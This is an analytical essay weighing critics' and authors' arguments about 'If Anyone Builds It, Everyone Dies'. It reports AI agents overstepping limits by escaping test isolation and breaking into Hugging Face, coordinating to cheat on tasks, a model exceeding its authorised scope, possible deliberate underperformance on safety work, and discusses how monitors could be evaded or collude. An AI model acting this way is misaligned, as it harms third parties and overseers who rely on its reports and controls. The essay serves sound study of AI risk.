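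Soares has since put the claim less absolutely. In September 2026 he wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, an essay for the news site Zeteo, that extinction is "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques. In *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, he compared the title to a warning about a bus going over a cliff. He said a tree might catch the bus, but it makes sense to stop before discussing the exact odds. This weaker claim could hold despite a good deal of uncertainty about Kraus's questions, but not if alignment turned out to be easy.

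### How hard alignment is

In a chapter called "A Cursed Problem", Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling a superintelligence to controlling a nuclear reaction and securing a computer, as well as to space probes. A nuclear reaction can feed on itself faster than its operators can respond. Computer security has to hold in even the strangest cases because an intelligent attacker will look for them, and here the attacker could be the superintelligence.

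All three comparisons support premise 5, that developers get no second attempt, so methods they tested on weak systems have to work the first time on a superintelligence. Soares told Exame that today's AI systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. If he is right, a method that has worked on these systems has never been tested on one that could succeed.

More testing would not settle whether developers could keep control of a superintelligence. If a model behaves safely in a million independent tests, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about three times in a million. A system that made a billion decisions could still fail about 3,000 times, although most failures would presumably be harmless. Passing more tests would lower this limit, but the limit would still apply only to situations like the ones tested, and developers cannot safely test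 what a model would do with a real chance to take over the world.

Critics reply that the change need not be so abrupt. Kraus says Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect "such a clean break" between AI that is weak enough to study and AI that is too powerful to correct. He suspects they expect intelligence to advance sharply once it passes some threshold, as it did when humans far surpassed chimpanzees. Collier describes MIRI's long-held idea behind this expectation, an intelligence explosion in which recursive self-improvement continues until a single system exceeds all of humanity. Kraus thinks that without such a jump, developers could keep using each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

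A reply in *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the forum LessWrong, grants that a world where mistakes kill you differs from one where they don't. But it suggests that the two may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

That is often true, but an American toaster would soon burn out in Australia, where the mains voltage is about twice as high. Engineers can predict this because they know what a toaster depends on, but they don't know what a language model's good behaviour depends on. Rob Bensinger of MIRI told the L.A. Times, in *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026), that developers know what data they put into AI systems but have very little ability to understand and control what the systems are after. The Australian example shows that safety might carry over to a superintelligence. To show that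 it probably would, somebody needs to explain what causes the good behaviour and why that cause will still be present when the system is much more capable.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also doesn't require a sudden jump in intelligence. An AI that improves gradually would still at some point become able to escape its developers' control. If it had behaved well until then only because it couldn't escape, the developers would have learned little from watching it.

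Kraus has other reasons to think that alignment may be easier than the book claims. Nobody oversaw human evolution, whereas engineers can pause a training run, try clever tests and change what they don't like. They also work for companies that need useful products and have to obey laws such as the EU's AI Act. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence is a harder problem than nuclear weapons, which can't copy or improve themselves. Kraus replies that nuclear weapons came from explosives that people made to kill, while AI grew mostly out of fairly harmless chat assistants. This is not very reassuring, because the agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 also grew out of those assistants.

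### Help from AI researchers, and two verdicts on finished models

Kraus's main reason for optimism is that AI systems could speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, but Kraus finds it hard to rule out a stage at which AI systems are both capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough to "consistently avoid murdering people".

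Results from 2026 suggest that part of this hope is realistic. In an August study, automated researchers mitigated all ten failures they targeted, which shows that present systems can help repair faults once the target is clear. Extending this result to superintelligence requires assuming that people will know which faults to look for, or that automated researchers will find them unaided. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Automated researchers that can fix known faults but can't discover new ones are of limited use against an AI that hides its faults.

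Mowshowitz also notes in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model that autumn, "underperforms on safety research tasks". OpenAI can probably fix this with training if the model lacks some skill. But deliberate underperformance would be evidence for premise 3, because the model would be pursuing something its developer did not want.

At the end of September OpenAI dropped the planned release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of what Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, calls alignment failures. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November.

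Both sides can use this episode. OpenAI is one of the richest and most experienced developers, and it had finished a model that didn't reliably respect its users' limits. That supports the claim that developers can't choose a model's goals at will. But OpenAI found the problem before the release and gave up a planned product because of it, which is what Kraus's step-by-step approach requires. Extending the critics' reading to superintelligence means assuming that a dangerous system would fail its tests too. An AI that recognised a test and understood what would follow from failing it might pass. The authors' reading also assumes something, that whatever OpenAI changed in the next model only covered up the fault. There is little evidence yet for either assumption.

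Anthropic was more favourable about its own work, rating the risk from misalignment as low in a September 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. In the same month, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger warned of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade. The two assessments are compatible, because the system card covers a present model and Hubinger was mostly talking about later ones. But the rating could be low either because the model has good motives or because it can't do much damage with bad ones. Only the first would be reassuring about a superintelligence, and even then the motives would have to stay the same as the system became more capable.

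### Whether a misaligned AI would succeed

A superintelligence with the wrong goals might still lose, because intelligence is not the same as power. Kraus reads the story of Sable as a list of precautions. Sable, an AI, starts thinking in a language its developers can't follow, steals its own weights and gains access to biological laboratories, which it uses to start a plague. If researchers treated the strange language as a warning, Sable's plans would be harder to hide. Better security at AI companies could stop the theft, and better security at the laboratories could stop the plague.

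Kraus also doubts that a superintelligence could invent decisive weapons as quickly as Sable does. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to run advanced simulations, learn all it can from existing data, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research enormously, but he thinks the microscopic self-replicating factories in the story might still be very difficult to make, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman.

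The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further, arguing that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander quotes this in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* and answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still and will eventually surpass people.

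Alexander's answer addresses whether AI can become smarter than humans, but not Pinker's point that the need to run experiments would slow down any mind, however clever. People have to experiment too, and would probably do it less well, so the delay wouldn't give them an advantage in knowledge. It would give them time, and perhaps a chance to notice an unusual laboratory, so how much it helps depends on whether anyone is watching.

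Kraus suggests that cheap, fast language models could continuously read a more powerful AI system's memories, emails and other output for signs of malice. If a takeover required 50 suspicious acts, and the monitors had an independent 10 percent chance of detecting each one, the AI would get through all 50 undetected only 0.5 percent of the time. This is a good reason to think that a long plot is harder to hide than a single bad act. The calculation fails if one trick evades the monitors every time, or if the monitors collude with the AI.

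Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to side with each other rather than with people. They argue that if nobody can align any of these systems properly, the systems could cooperate and leave people out. The reviewer for The Argument mentions that AI models can already send each other messages that look like ordinary sequences of numbers but carry a hidden meaning, which in one case was only a favourite animal. The example shows that models can communicate in a way people could easily overlook, but it doesn't show that they wish to conspire.

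### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident at OpenAI is a much larger example. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages with one another, according to METR findings reported in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Some 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). No OpenAI customer data was affected.

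In their first-anniversary essay, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien describe the agents as a series of secret "civilizations", a term from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The agents debated, pressured each other, chose leaders, and coordinated to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. The word "civilization" makes the episode sound more like a rebellion than it needs to. The cooperation is striking enough, because nobody had asked for it and OpenAI had tried to prevent it.

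OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI adds that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had turned to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". It calls this the most severe activity of its kind that it has found in its models. Soares's description of AI systems in Exame fits the incident well. He says they learn tendencies instead of following instructions, so training on huge numbers of hard problems teaches them whatever helps, including gathering resources and cheating.

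This is strong evidence for premise 2, since the agents steered around obstacles toward an outcome. It is weaker evidence for premise 3. The agents seem to have aimed at succeeding at the task, which is close to what their training rewarded, but they did not stay within the limits on how to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires goals strange enough that a superintelligence would have no use for people. An ordinary goal such as passing a test could be enough if the AI would do anything to pass, but nothing that happened in July shows that the agents would have gone that far.

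Engadget, in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, takes the critics' view that the cause was a failure of safeguards and that rogue agents are not about to take over everything. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests to measure what the models could do. The company says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. That may well be true, although only OpenAI can check it. But the isolation was meant to work during the tests, and the agents got past it. So the critics have to assume that people will leave every safeguard on and that at least one will hold against a far more capable system. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed later that month also happened during misconfigured tests, which makes them weaker evidence about normal use, but they also show how easily careful companies make mistakes.

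Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly one that ordinary engineering could fix. He also complains that OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the models' own reasoning. Better isolation and monitoring should end such incidents unless he is right, in which case more capable agents will keep finding new ways around each fix.

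The incident also bears on Kraus's hope that AI systems would keep each other in check. According to Engadget, some agents objected to certain tasks on ethical grounds, and others continued the break-in in their place, so the objections did not stop it. But the agents ran on only two models, both made by OpenAI, so they probably shared many faults. Monitors from several developers, with an easy way to alert a person, would be a fairer test of his idea.

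### What happens before the first superhuman system

Kraus thinks the story of Sable leaves out how the rest of the world would change while AI improved. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis from the start, yet the company that built it does no real safety testing, there are no meaningful regulations, and intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus calls these assumptions unrealistic for 2025 and seriously implausible for a future with AI as capable as Sable.

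The events of 2026 allow a partial check of the story. By November the world looked rather different from it, and Kraus was right that people would not stay oblivious to the danger throughout. OpenAI had dropped a model for safety reasons. It had also traced the July attack to its own agents on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and disclosed this two days later. Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic had drawn more than 150 million views within days, and the L.A. Times reports that it caught the attention of legislators who had mostly avoided the subject. The leading companies had signed a White House accord on AI safety, which Mowshowitz says calls for outside evaluators to work inside the companies.

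The warnings did less good inside OpenAI. Engadget reports that people there noticed in May that agents were communicating and reaching the internet, and that OpenAI blocked the access. Through June, the agents kept finding other ways out. When their activity caused an outage in early July, the managers who dealt with it didn't know what the agents had been doing or why it mattered. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. ITPro reports that OpenAI has admitted that the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

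This weakens the gradual-learning reply more than the break-in itself does. The reply depends on people noticing small failures and learning from them before a large one. Here people noticed a small failure and reacted to it but missed its significance, even though their company employs alignment researchers and had good reason to care. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists difficult tasks without a safe exit among the factors behind the incident. Developers can easily fix that fault now that they know about it, so they did learn something, but only after the damage was done.

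Yudkowsky and Soares say in the supplement that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus objects that assessing such a sweeping claim would take another book. The response in 2026 was quick but mostly voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all releasing new models again by November. This response was better than the one in the book's Sable scenario, but much weaker than the book asks for.

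How many lessons people can learn also depends on how much time they have. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra a little under eight weeks after dropping that model. At that pace, a year would allow six or seven rounds of finding a fault and trying again. That might be enough if each round removed a serious problem for good, but not if every new model brought problems of its own. Mowshowitz thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much, and says that things could still look mostly normal when 2029 arrives, which would leave time for many more rounds.

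### Findings that would count against each side

Evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares would have to come from models that could get away with misbehaving. The most useful finding would be that agents repeatedly discovered a real way out of their restrictions, had something to gain by using it, and reported it instead. Researchers would also need good reason to think the agents hadn't recognised a test. Another useful finding would be a method that removed a hidden goal from one model and kept working, unchanged, on several much more capable ones. Researchers could test this by having one team plant the goal and a second team, which doesn't know what it is, look for it. If the second team kept succeeding as the models improved, it would be much harder to claim that nobody can check an AI's goals in advance.

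The critics' case would be badly weakened if a safety method worked well for several generations of models and then suddenly failed on the next, because Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such a break. It would be weakened almost as much if researchers later found that a model had behaved well in its safety tests only because it knew about them. Kraus's monitoring proposal would suffer most if the monitors concealed misbehaviour by the systems they were supposed to watch. If agents broke into another company with every safeguard switched on, Engadget's explanation of what happened in July would not apply.

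## Which criticisms addressed the argument and which addressed the authors

Some reviewers were more interested in whether Yudkowsky is a serious person than in whether the book's premises are true. Experiments on AI agents can help to settle only the second question. The reviewer for The Argument admitted that there was a lot to say about Yudkowsky but left it out. When a book claims that everyone will die if tech companies succeed at their current plans, the reviewer wrote, all that matters is whether the claim is correct.

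Most reviewers were less strict, and many wrote about the argument and the authors in the same paragraph. Separating the two takes some care.

### Two questions to ask of a criticism

A criticism addresses the argument rather than the authors if it would still stand had someone else written the same text. We can sort such criticisms by which of the five premises, or which part of the ban, they weaken.

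Rod Brooks's objection that robots spread too slowly to overwhelm people would apply no matter who wrote the book, and if it is right, it weakens premise 4. The remark that Yudkowsky never went to college addresses only him. A complaint that the parables are patronising would also apply to any author, but it weakens no premise, because a patronising story can illustrate a true claim.

Praise can also address the authors instead of the argument. Prosenjit Datta's comment that they have "serious credentials" has no bearing on whether training gives an AI the wrong goals.

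A fact about an author can still matter when readers have to rely on his word, as a jury relies on a witness's. Readers can judge for themselves what sucralose or Stockfish shows about AI, so the character of Yudkowsky and Soares makes little difference there. But Yudkowsky's record is relevant to his estimate of 99.5 percent, because the estimate rests partly on years of failed work that nobody else can inspect.

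### Style

Stephen Marche's New York Times review of three books on AI appeared on 27 August 2025, almost three weeks before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published. *A.I. Primers* (Simanaitis, 2025) quotes his verdict on each. Marche preferred Richard Susskind's *How to Think About AI*, which he thought avoided both fear-mongering and casual dismissal. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares's book "reads like a Scientology manual", with unhelpful parables and QR codes that lead to extra notes. He compared following its tangents to being locked in a room with the most annoying students from college while they tried mushrooms for the first time.

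Those jokes are about what the book is like to read. They could be made about any author, and they don't address any of the five premises. But Marche also reports a criticism of the argument. He writes that critics of AI "doomerism" complain that it fails to define words such as "intelligence", "superintelligence" and "will", and that it becomes vague at the key moments and so belongs with science fiction.

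Nobody could assess premises 2 and 4 if their terms had no meaning, but the book defines intelligence and superintelligence, and its online supplement, linked by QR codes, explains what it means for an AI to "want" something. The charge of vagueness is stronger against the book's account of how every human would die, which is the part Gary Marcus criticised as vague.

Marche also observed that superintelligent overlords are still just around the corner, as they were last year and the year before. That is a reasonable complaint about the industry's promises and some of Yudkowsky's old forecasts, but it doesn't address the book's thesis, which sets no date for superintelligence.

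Grace Byron reviewed the book for the Washington Post on 28 September, and part of her review ran in the Las Vegas Review-Journal as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* She found the predictions terrifying but "not all equally convincing", and she thought the arguments were belaboured and there were too many fables. Some of the parables struck her as gibberish that talked both down and up to the reader. She granted that Yudkowsky and Soares are experts, but she thought the book often sounded like a disgruntled letter from "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored".

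"Patriarchs" would not apply if someone else had written the book, and the rest of the phrase is a guess about why the authors sound as they do. Her complaint that the book's instructions are vague would apply whoever had written it, and it concerns the ban. That complaint is fair to the printed book, which only sketches the proposal, but less fair to the authors, whose draft treaty sets deadlines in days and hours.

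Byron adds that they ignore other reasons to oppose AI, including job losses, damage to the environment and racism. Any author could have left these out, so this is a criticism of the text, but it doesn't show that extinction is less likely. If anything, a reader who shares her concerns has more reasons to want AI development stopped.

A reviewer's opinion of the prose also doesn't reliably indicate their opinion of the thesis. Transformer's reviewer found the book a chore but still thought it should be a wake-up call, while Ian Leslie enjoyed it and was not convinced.

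### Schooling and associations

Yudkowsky's lack of formal education comes up often. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* mentions that he never attended college, then calls him a stubbornly original theorist.

In the New Statesman of 28 October, Watkins is far less kind. He describes Yudkowsky as a boy who thought he was outsmarting his teachers, left mainstream schooling after some form of burnout at 11, and grew up to write a 661,619-word Harry Potter novel. Watkins concludes that Yudkowsky "is not a serious person" and that treating him as one is bad for everybody.

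An author's missing degree matters only where readers have to take his word. They hardly have to for premise 1, since any machine-learning textbook explains how training adjusts the weights, and even James Ball, who disliked the book intensely, thought it explained current models well. The authors' expertise matters more on subjects other than AI. In the British edition of The Spectator, Ball notes that they often admit to stepping outside their expertise but then make "huge, confident recommendations". Soares's past as a software engineer at Google doesn't help him judge whether China would tolerate an American strike on North Korea, and a reader has good reason to trust a specialist in Chinese foreign policy more on that question.

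Watkins also objects to Yudkowsky's associations. The investor Peter Thiel gave MIRI early funding. Elon Musk and the singer Grimes bonded over a joke about Roko's Basilisk, an idea from LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded. Sam Altman has suggested that Yudkowsky deserves the Nobel Peace Prize. Watkins blames the same style of thinking for the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud. He calls the subculture around LessWrong an often racist cult but gives no example of the racism.

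Paul Wood, in the American edition of The Spectator, discusses Roko's Basilisk, the hypothesis that a future AI will punish everyone who failed to help bring it about, including people who died long before. He says the idea came from a user of the forum. Yudkowsky didn't write the post, and the book doesn't rely on the idea. Byron also mentions it, but she credits the book with mostly avoiding such ideas.

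None of these associations would apply if someone else had written the book, and some suggest loyalties that the book contradicts. Watkins quotes Thiel as saying that regulating AI hastens the Antichrist, yet the book asks for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

Associations do matter to readers who judge a claim by how many people agree with it. If ten people took their estimate of the danger from Yudkowsky, their agreement is about as much evidence as one opinion. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) suspected that people in the field were more frightened than they needed to be because they deferred to Yudkowsky, or to others who had. Garfinkel thinks that misaligned AI deserves extremely serious attention, possibly more than any other threat to humanity's existence, but he wants people to reach that view for reasons other than trust in Yudkowsky.

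### Motives

Watkins thinks the book is really about Yudkowsky's fear of dying. After Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda died in 2004, aged 19, Yudkowsky wrote in a eulogy that no sentient being deserves death, and he gave $1,800 to his own institute in Yehuda's memory. Watkins finds the eulogy moving, but he much prefers the philosopher Simone Weil, who thought people should accept death and empty themselves of ego to approach God. He also says he can't tell whether AI will kill us all.

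A hatred of death might explain why Yudkowsky wrote the book, but it wouldn't make any of the book's premises false. It also doesn't explain his change of mind very well. As a young man he hoped superintelligence would let people live forever, so hating death would have given him a strong reason to keep believing it would be friendly, yet he came to believe the opposite.

Watkins does address the argument in one passage. He says that Sable is meant to be radically inhuman but wants to go on existing and get its way, as a comic-book superhero might. Weil's God, by contrast, withdraws from the universe to leave room for it, and in the film *Her*, AI assistants merge into a superintelligence that leaves. If a real superintelligence left, the book would be wrong whoever had written it. But Watkins offers no reason to expect this, and an AI with any use for matter and energy would have to ignore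 the nearest supply in order to leave.

Watkins also suspects a plan to "sane-wash" Yudkowsky for people who buy books in airports, partly by dropping his talk of nuclear strikes on data centres. But the book is more open than this suggests, and Konstantinou, in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, quotes its explanation that a ban might be worth war with a nuclear power "because data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons".

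The philosopher Émile Torres makes a more serious charge of concealment in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. According to Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence as soon as someone can control it, and expect it to bring immortality, minds that run on computers, and a universe full of digital posthumans who will take our place. Torres distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it also leaves no posthuman descendants. Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction and let readers assume otherwise.

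Torres cites as evidence a 2024 MIRI report, which says that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". Torres also cites conversations in which Yudkowsky discussed giving up humanity. In one, he said he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were a reliable way, and the only way, to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. In another, he imagined clearing the humans off the Earth and leaving it as a park.

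This clearly shows that Yudkowsky and MIRI want superintelligence eventually, but it is weaker evidence that the authors don't care whether our species survives. Yudkowsky added that nobody actually faces a choice about making the sacrifice. In the conversation about the park, he also saw a case for letting living people choose eternal youth with no changes to their brains. All the remarks are his, so they show little about Soares.

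The authors haven't really hidden their hopes either. Yudkowsky described his to Sigal Samuel, and the book's supplement expresses the same ones. But Torres also quotes the book's statement that humanity "could still decide not to build it", and someone who read only the printed book could easily conclude that the authors never want anyone to build a superintelligence.

The dispute about posthumans would vanish if someone else had written the book, and the book's premises would be unaffected. Torres accepts the main conclusion, writing that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone by default, perhaps as carelessly as people destroy ant colonies when they build a road. Torres doubts only that such a machine is close to being built.

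Torres also disagrees with the authors about what should follow a halt. The authors think alignment is possible in principle, but Torres sees no reason to believe anyone could keep control of a system that constantly rewrites itself. Torres quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent safety of this kind to a perpetual motion machine, and therefore wants the ban to be permanent.

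The comparison with perpetual motion goes too far, because physics rules out such machines and nobody has a similar proof about AI. A system with good goals would also have a reason to protect them whenever it changed its own code, much as a loving parent would refuse a pill that would stop them loving their child. Still, the comparison is a criticism of the book's argument, not of its authors.

The authors' hopes matter to people considering joining their campaign. Scher and colleagues would end the halt once alignment research had produced years of successful results. Someone who supports a halt to keep the world human might find that ending nearly as bad as the danger the halt is meant to prevent. They should care a great deal about who drafts the conditions for lifting the ban and what the drafters hope will happen afterwards.

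### Failed predictions

Torres begins with a list of Yudkowsky's predictions that didn't come true, and Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions one of them. In some cases Yudkowsky originally claimed less than the retellings suggest, and in one case his original statement was worse than the retelling.

According to Shariatmadari, Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Yudkowsky was about 20 when he wrote the 1999 essay that Garfinkel quotes. In it, he gave 2010 as his guess for when nanotechnology (machines that could build things atom by atom) would arrive, but he gave no date for extinction. He did think that someone would almost certainly misuse the technology, and that humanity would either create superintelligence or wipe itself out. So he expected a catastrophe unless superintelligence came first,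 but nanotechnology did not arrive when he had guessed.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed that programmers build a "seed AI", at first less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, and finish it before nanotechnology could kill everyone. Yudkowsky used "Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than ours. He set a target of 2010 and preferred 2005. It would be unfair to count these dates as failed forecasts, because he said that the target was not the most likely date and that both technologies might develop more slowly.

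Yudkowsky's real forecasts for superintelligence came closer as the years passed. A 1996 mailing-list message, *Nanotechnology*, which recommends his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, gives a date of about 2025. That date can be reconstructed from the message's estimates of 10^12 operations per second for the computers of the time and 10^17 for the human brain. Closing that gap takes about 17 doublings in speed, which at 18 months each last 25 years, until 2021. After that the computers do the research themselves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 18 months, the next nine, then four and a half, and so on. The total approaches three years, which gives a date of 2024 or 2025. This might be why Torres says that Yudkowsky first predicted 2021 and then 2025. The message later calls its own arguments "totally implausible".

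By January 2001 a reader named Jim Fehlinger had noticed that Yudkowsky's predicted date had changed from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, defended the latest date. He said the range still extended to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond" the expected point. The forecast failed, though the 2035 date he had abandoned could still turn out to be right.

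He gave the earlier date mainly because he had worked out how to build the machine himself, on a cluster of ordinary computers. He also pointed out that brain cells fire only about 200 times a second. He reasoned that the brain needs its enormous parallel power mostly to make up for this slowness, so a computer could match it with a thousandth or even a ten-thousandth of the power he had previously assumed. The book's claim about how fast a superintelligence would think also relies on brain cells being slow, so readers have a reason to check it.

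Yudkowsky asks visitors to his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. People change after 21, and it would be silly to hold every teenage post against him. Garfinkel thinks the early forecasts are still informative, because Yudkowsky was already deeply involved in the subject and his earlier fear of nanotechnology closely resembles his present fear of AI.

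A later example, from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, is harder to excuse. Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement, with little computing power, writing a program that would rewrite itself and set off an intelligence explosion. When Hanson pressed him, he suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10^20 in not much more than a week. AI has since advanced by using vast amounts of computation and data, which is nearer to what Hanson expected.

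Garfinkel warns that he deliberately chose bad predictions and that a complete survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. His list therefore shows that Yudkowsky has been very confident and wrong, but it doesn't show how often. Garfinkel also gave himself about a 50 percent chance of having to correct something.

None of the five premises depends on these forecasts, but Yudkowsky's record affects how much weight to give his warnings. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 frightening technologies are deadly, and that he warns about 90 of those. If he also raises false alarms about 90 of the 900 harmless ones, half his warnings are right, so hearing one should raise a reader's estimate of the danger from 10 percent to 50 percent. If he raises 540 false alarms, 90 of his 630 warnings are right, and the estimate should rise only to about 14 percent.

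So a poor record can take away most of a warning's value, but it can't push the estimate below the reader's initial 10 percent unless Yudkowsky is more likely to warn about harmless things than deadly ones. Shariatmadari was right that a "serial doom-monger" can still be correct. A reader who follows the argument and finds it convincing can mostly ignore the record, but one who believes in the danger because Yudkowsky is 99.5 percent sure should pay close attention to it. The mistakes are also Yudkowsky's alone, so they count against Soares's 95 percent only to the extent that Soares got his confidence from Yudkowsky.

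### Sixteen reviews compared

The table sorts 16 reviews by what they mainly discuss. The categories are an interpretation that no reviewer proposed, and another reader could reasonably place several of the reviews differently.

| Outlet | Reviewer | Date | The extinction claim | The ban | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Marche | 27 Aug 2025 | Doubtful | Unclear | Style, some argument |
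| Wired | Levy | 5 Sept 2025 | Improbable, can't exclude it | Less likely than the catastrophe | Argument |
| New Scientist | Aron | 8 Sept 2025 | Rejects it | Would work on other problems | Argument |
| The Times | Whipple | 13 Sept 2025 | Credible | Sees no way out | Argument |
| The Atlantic | Becker | 19 Sept 2025 | Rejects it | Unclear | Argument, and whom it helps |
| The Guardian | Shariatmadari | 22 Sept 2025 | Takes it seriously | Wants some action | Argument |
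| The Spectator (US) | Wood | 23 Sept 2025 | Worth acting on even if unlikely | In favour | Argument |
| Washington Post | Byron | 28 Sept 2025 | Partly convinced | Finds it vague | Style |
| Asterisk | Collier | Sept 2025 | Worried, but finds the case weak | "Draconian" | Argument and authors |
| New Zealand Listener | McLauchlan | 21 Oct 2025 | Leaves it open | Doubts it will happen | Argument |
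| New Statesman | Watkins | 28 Oct 2025 | Can't tell | No view | Authors |
| The Spectator (UK) | Ball | 2025 | Not convinced | Could start a nuclear war | Argument, policy and style |
| Times Literary Supplement | Marcus | 2025 | Exaggerated | Unclear | Argument |
| The Argument | Staff reviewer | 2025 | Possible, not proven | Doubts the world will agree | Argument |
| Truthdig | Torres | 2025 | Agrees, if nobody can control it | Wants it to be permanent | Authors' motives |
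| ARC | Konstantinou | Undated | Hard to say | Open to a coalition, fears surveillance | Argument and authors |

Four of the 16 reviews, by Marche, Byron, Watkins and Torres, are mainly about the authors or their prose. These reviewers range from doubting the thesis to agreeing with it, so a reviewer's contempt for Yudkowsky doesn't mean the reviewer thinks AI is safe. Torres attacks the authors more harshly than Aron does but is much closer to their conclusion.

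The essay by Konstantinou, who teaches English at the University of Maryland, is hard to classify as criticism of the argument or of the authors. It is subtitled *AI doomerism as fan fiction* and begins with Yudkowsky's life. Konstantinou quotes Yudkowsky's 1998 declaration that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity. He also describes a 2010 party at which Yudkowsky introduced two founders of the AI company DeepMind to Thiel, who became the company's first major investor with $2.25 million.

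Several objections do not depend on biography. Konstantinou objects to premise 3 because he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares confuse the huge range of preferences a mind could have with those a future AI is likely to have. He objects to premise 4 by saying that wanting to cross a street doesn't compel him to conquer the city, even if conquest would make crossing slightly easier. This assumes that conquest takes a lot of effort, which might not be true for a superintelligence.

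Konstantinou objects to the ban because a dangerous AI might one day fit in a data centre too small for inspectors to find. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, he argues, so far more efficient algorithms must be possible. He fears that anyone as sure of doom as the authors could justify total surveillance to stop such an AI. His main worry is that alignment will succeed and leave powerful AI serving a handful of executives and generals.

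These objections make his essay mostly a criticism of the argument. But he also asks whether people who reject the authors' hopes for a posthuman future should join them in a coalition against AI. The biography is useful for that question, because people deciding whether to join a campaign have good reason to ask what its leaders want.

Collier's review criticises the text, but one sentence criticises the authors, which makes the review difficult to classify. She calls the book less coherent than the authors' earlier writing and says it doesn't fully explain some of its premises. But she thinks its biggest weakness is that both authors are "persistently unable to update their priors", meaning that they don't revise their beliefs in response to new evidence.

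It isn't obviously true of Yudkowsky either. He once wanted to build the superintelligence he now wants to ban. Garfinkel reports that Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50 percent in the early 2010s, about half his present figure.

Collier's remark is based on an argument. She thinks the book still assumes an intelligence explosion in a single system, which is close to what Yudkowsky told Hanson in 2008. Her objection, which would apply whoever wrote the book, is that this kind of progress has become less likely since then. That would weaken premise 5.

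An answer to her would have to address AI rather than Yudkowsky's character. METR's findings at Anthropic make self-improvement look more plausible than it did when she wrote. But the acceleration there depends on enormous data centres and on people directing the research, neither of which was part of the scenario Yudkowsky described in 2008.
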